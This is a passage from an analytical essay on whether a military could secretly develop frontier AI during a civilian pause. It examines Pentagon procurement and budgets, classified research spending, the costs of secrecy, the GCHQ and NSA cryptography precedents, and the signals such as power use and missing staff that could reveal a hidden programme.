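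Procurement can also delay a successful prototype. Research money pays for the prototype, but the money to buy and run the finished product usually comes from another part of the budget, often controlled by a different organisation. That organisation may need to request the money up to two years ahead, and if it has not, the supplier may have to wait. Defence officials call this the "valley of death". In a survey by MeriTalk, a trade publication, 95% of respondents called AI essential to the mission, but fewer than a quarter reported using it at scale across their work. The survey is weak evidence because it does not establish that the budget caused the delay.

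The Pentagon has several ways to sign contracts faster. An *other transaction agreement* can pay for a prototype outside most of the usual procurement rules. If the supplier won the agreement in a competition and the prototype succeeds, the department can order production without another competition. OpenAI and Anthropic received agreements of this type in 2025. Under a *commercial solutions opening*, the department describes a problem and companies propose products. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, aims to award such contracts within 60 to 90 days. These methods let the department spend money faster, but Congress still has to provide it.

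The January 2026 reforms aimed to reduce the department's internal delays. Hegseth created a "barrier removal" team that can waive any requirement not set by law, according to Lopez. He also ordered reports at least monthly on how quickly the main AI projects were deploying, and told each service to list its data within 30 days. The strategy memorandum set a target of installing new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If the department met this target, it would rarely be more than one release behind the public.

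Difficult changes still seem to be slow despite the reforms, since replacing Claude took more than seven months. The reforms also could not change the budget calendar, because much of it depends on Congress. So far, they have helped the Pentagon more with obtaining companies' models than with funding one of its own.

Slow procurement would matter less in a pause because companies would not be producing new models for the armed forces to keep up with. But the ordinary buying cycle would still take up 21 months of the three years in which the armed forces are supposed to overtake the companies. Officials could save time by moving existing money, though moving large sums requires the consent of congressional committees. Congress can also act fast when it is frightened, as it did when it approved $40 billion in emergency spending three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The buying cycle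 would therefore delay a programme much less if officials considered it urgent rather than just useful.

### How much military research is secret

The published budget contradicts the claim, made by some people who expect military AI to take over, that the United States already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on mostly secret military research. Research, development and testing received $210.4 billion in 2026, and the public tables assign most of that money to named programmes, which leaves less than half for secret ones.

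An older estimate suggests that a much smaller share is classified. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank, found about $36 billion for classified research and purchases in the 2010 defence request, less than a fifth of all the research and purchasing money in it. A fifth of the 2026 research budget would be about $42 billion. Intelligence agencies received about $106 billion in 2024, but much of that was already inside the defence budget, and it paid for satellites, salaries and operations as well as research.

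The claim is more plausible if "secret" includes programmes with public names and budgets but classified technical details, such as the B-21 bomber. But that kind of secrecy would not conceal the existence of a frontier AI programme.

Even at the lower figure of $42 billion, the secret research budget would be about five times the annual cost of the chips in the earlier estimate, which leaves room for a secret AI programme. The department would have to take the money from other secret projects, whose sponsors would object, but the public would not see the dispute. The programme would also be missing from the Pentagon's inventory of AI activities if the inventory still left out classified work, as GAO reported in 2022.

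### What classification costs a research programme

Secret research is slow partly for practical reasons. In a sealed facility, guards control the entrances, computers have no connection to outside networks, and staff leave their phones and fitness trackers outside, according to AI Frontiers. Managers divide the work into compartments so few people can see more than one part. An engineer whose training run fails cannot ask a friend at another company for help, and new open-source software may need a security review before anyone can install it.

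Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If each reader has a 1% chance of noticing a subtle error, the chance that at least one will notice it is 18% among 20 cleared colleagues and 95% among 300 readers of a published paper. Secrecy can hide mistakes in policy too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that it contributed to Cold War scares such as the "missile gap", when Americans believed the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than it did.

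A programme could reduce the burden of secrecy by protecting only its most sensitive parts. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to secure AI models, told AI Frontiers that most laboratory staff do not need to read the full model's weights. The strictest security rules could therefore apply to small groups. This would help prevent theft, but hiding the programme's existence would require everyone involved to keep quiet.

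Closing the civilian laboratories would not make any of these rules less burdensome. It would deprive secret teams of the public research that now helps them avoid wasting time, although they would no longer have to keep up with faster competitors.

### The precedent of cryptography

Cryptography is the best evidence that a secret agency can stay ahead of public research for years. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that this was unnecessary in principle, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. In Cocks's method, the receiver multiplies two large primes and publishes the result, which anyone can use to encode a message. An eavesdropper would have to work out the original primes to decode it, which is extremely slow if the numbers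 are large enough.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea of *public-key cryptography*, along with a method for strangers to agree on a key. Malcolm Williamson had found the same method at GCHQ nearly three years earlier. Three researchers at MIT rediscovered Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ had been about six years ahead on the idea and three or four on the methods, but had made little use of them, partly because computers were still slow. It didn't reveal its discoveries until 1997.

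American agencies kept a longer lead in *differential cryptanalysis*, a technique that compares how a cipher encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, which can reveal information about the key. IBM researchers had discovered it by 1974 while designing the cipher that became the US government's standard. The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, already knew about it, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. The Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in about 1990 and found that IBM's cipher resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had designed it to do so.

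Both leads ended when outsiders made the same discoveries independently. Far fewer outsiders would be looking during a civilian pause, so a military team that found a much better way to train models could keep its advantage for longer than GCHQ did. The precedent therefore supports the displacement argument more strongly in a pause than it does today.

The comparison is limited because a few mathematicians could make these discoveries without much equipment, whereas frontier AI also needs enormous computers. A secret discovery might reduce that need. Repeating Grok 4's training in a year would take 40,000 H100 chips, but a method ten times as efficient would need only 4,000. Those would draw about 7 megawatts, which would be easy to overlook.

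### Could a hidden programme exist now?

A secret programme could probably reach the level of mid-2025 AI even with known methods. It would need 40,000 chips, less than 1% of what the five leading developers had at the end of 2025, and the government could rent them through a cloud company. The power supply would not be unusual either, since the NSA's data centre in Utah, which is publicly known although its contents are secret, was designed to draw 65 megawatts.

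Secretly keeping pace with the companies would be much harder. A training run of 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the estimated scale for late 2026, would occupy about 360,000 H100s for a year and draw roughly 600 megawatts, three-quarters of San Diego's average electricity use. Local people, power companies and foreign intelligence agencies would notice a site of that size and want to know who was using it.

Missing staff could also reveal the programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they might be building a bomb. A lack of papers would reveal less today because AI companies already keep their best methods private. But the community of frontier developers is small, and a few hundred of them could hardly leave for unnamed jobs without their colleagues noticing.

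On this evidence, a military could plausibly have a secret model one or two years behind the companies' models, but it is unlikely to have one ahead of them unless its programme has found a much more efficient method.

A pause would make all these signs harder to interpret. The chips would already be in place, and a data centre that kept using electricity could be serving old models to customers. Thousands of researchers would be changing jobs at once, so nobody would think it odd if a few hundred disappeared. But people who wanted the pause to succeed would search much harder for violations, and some of the researchers approached by the military might report the approach to them.

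The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, yet most of the American public did not know about it until August 1945. Klaus Fuchs and other spies had told the Soviet Union about it years earlier. A government might likewise be able to keep a military AI programme secret from its own voters for longer than from its rivals.
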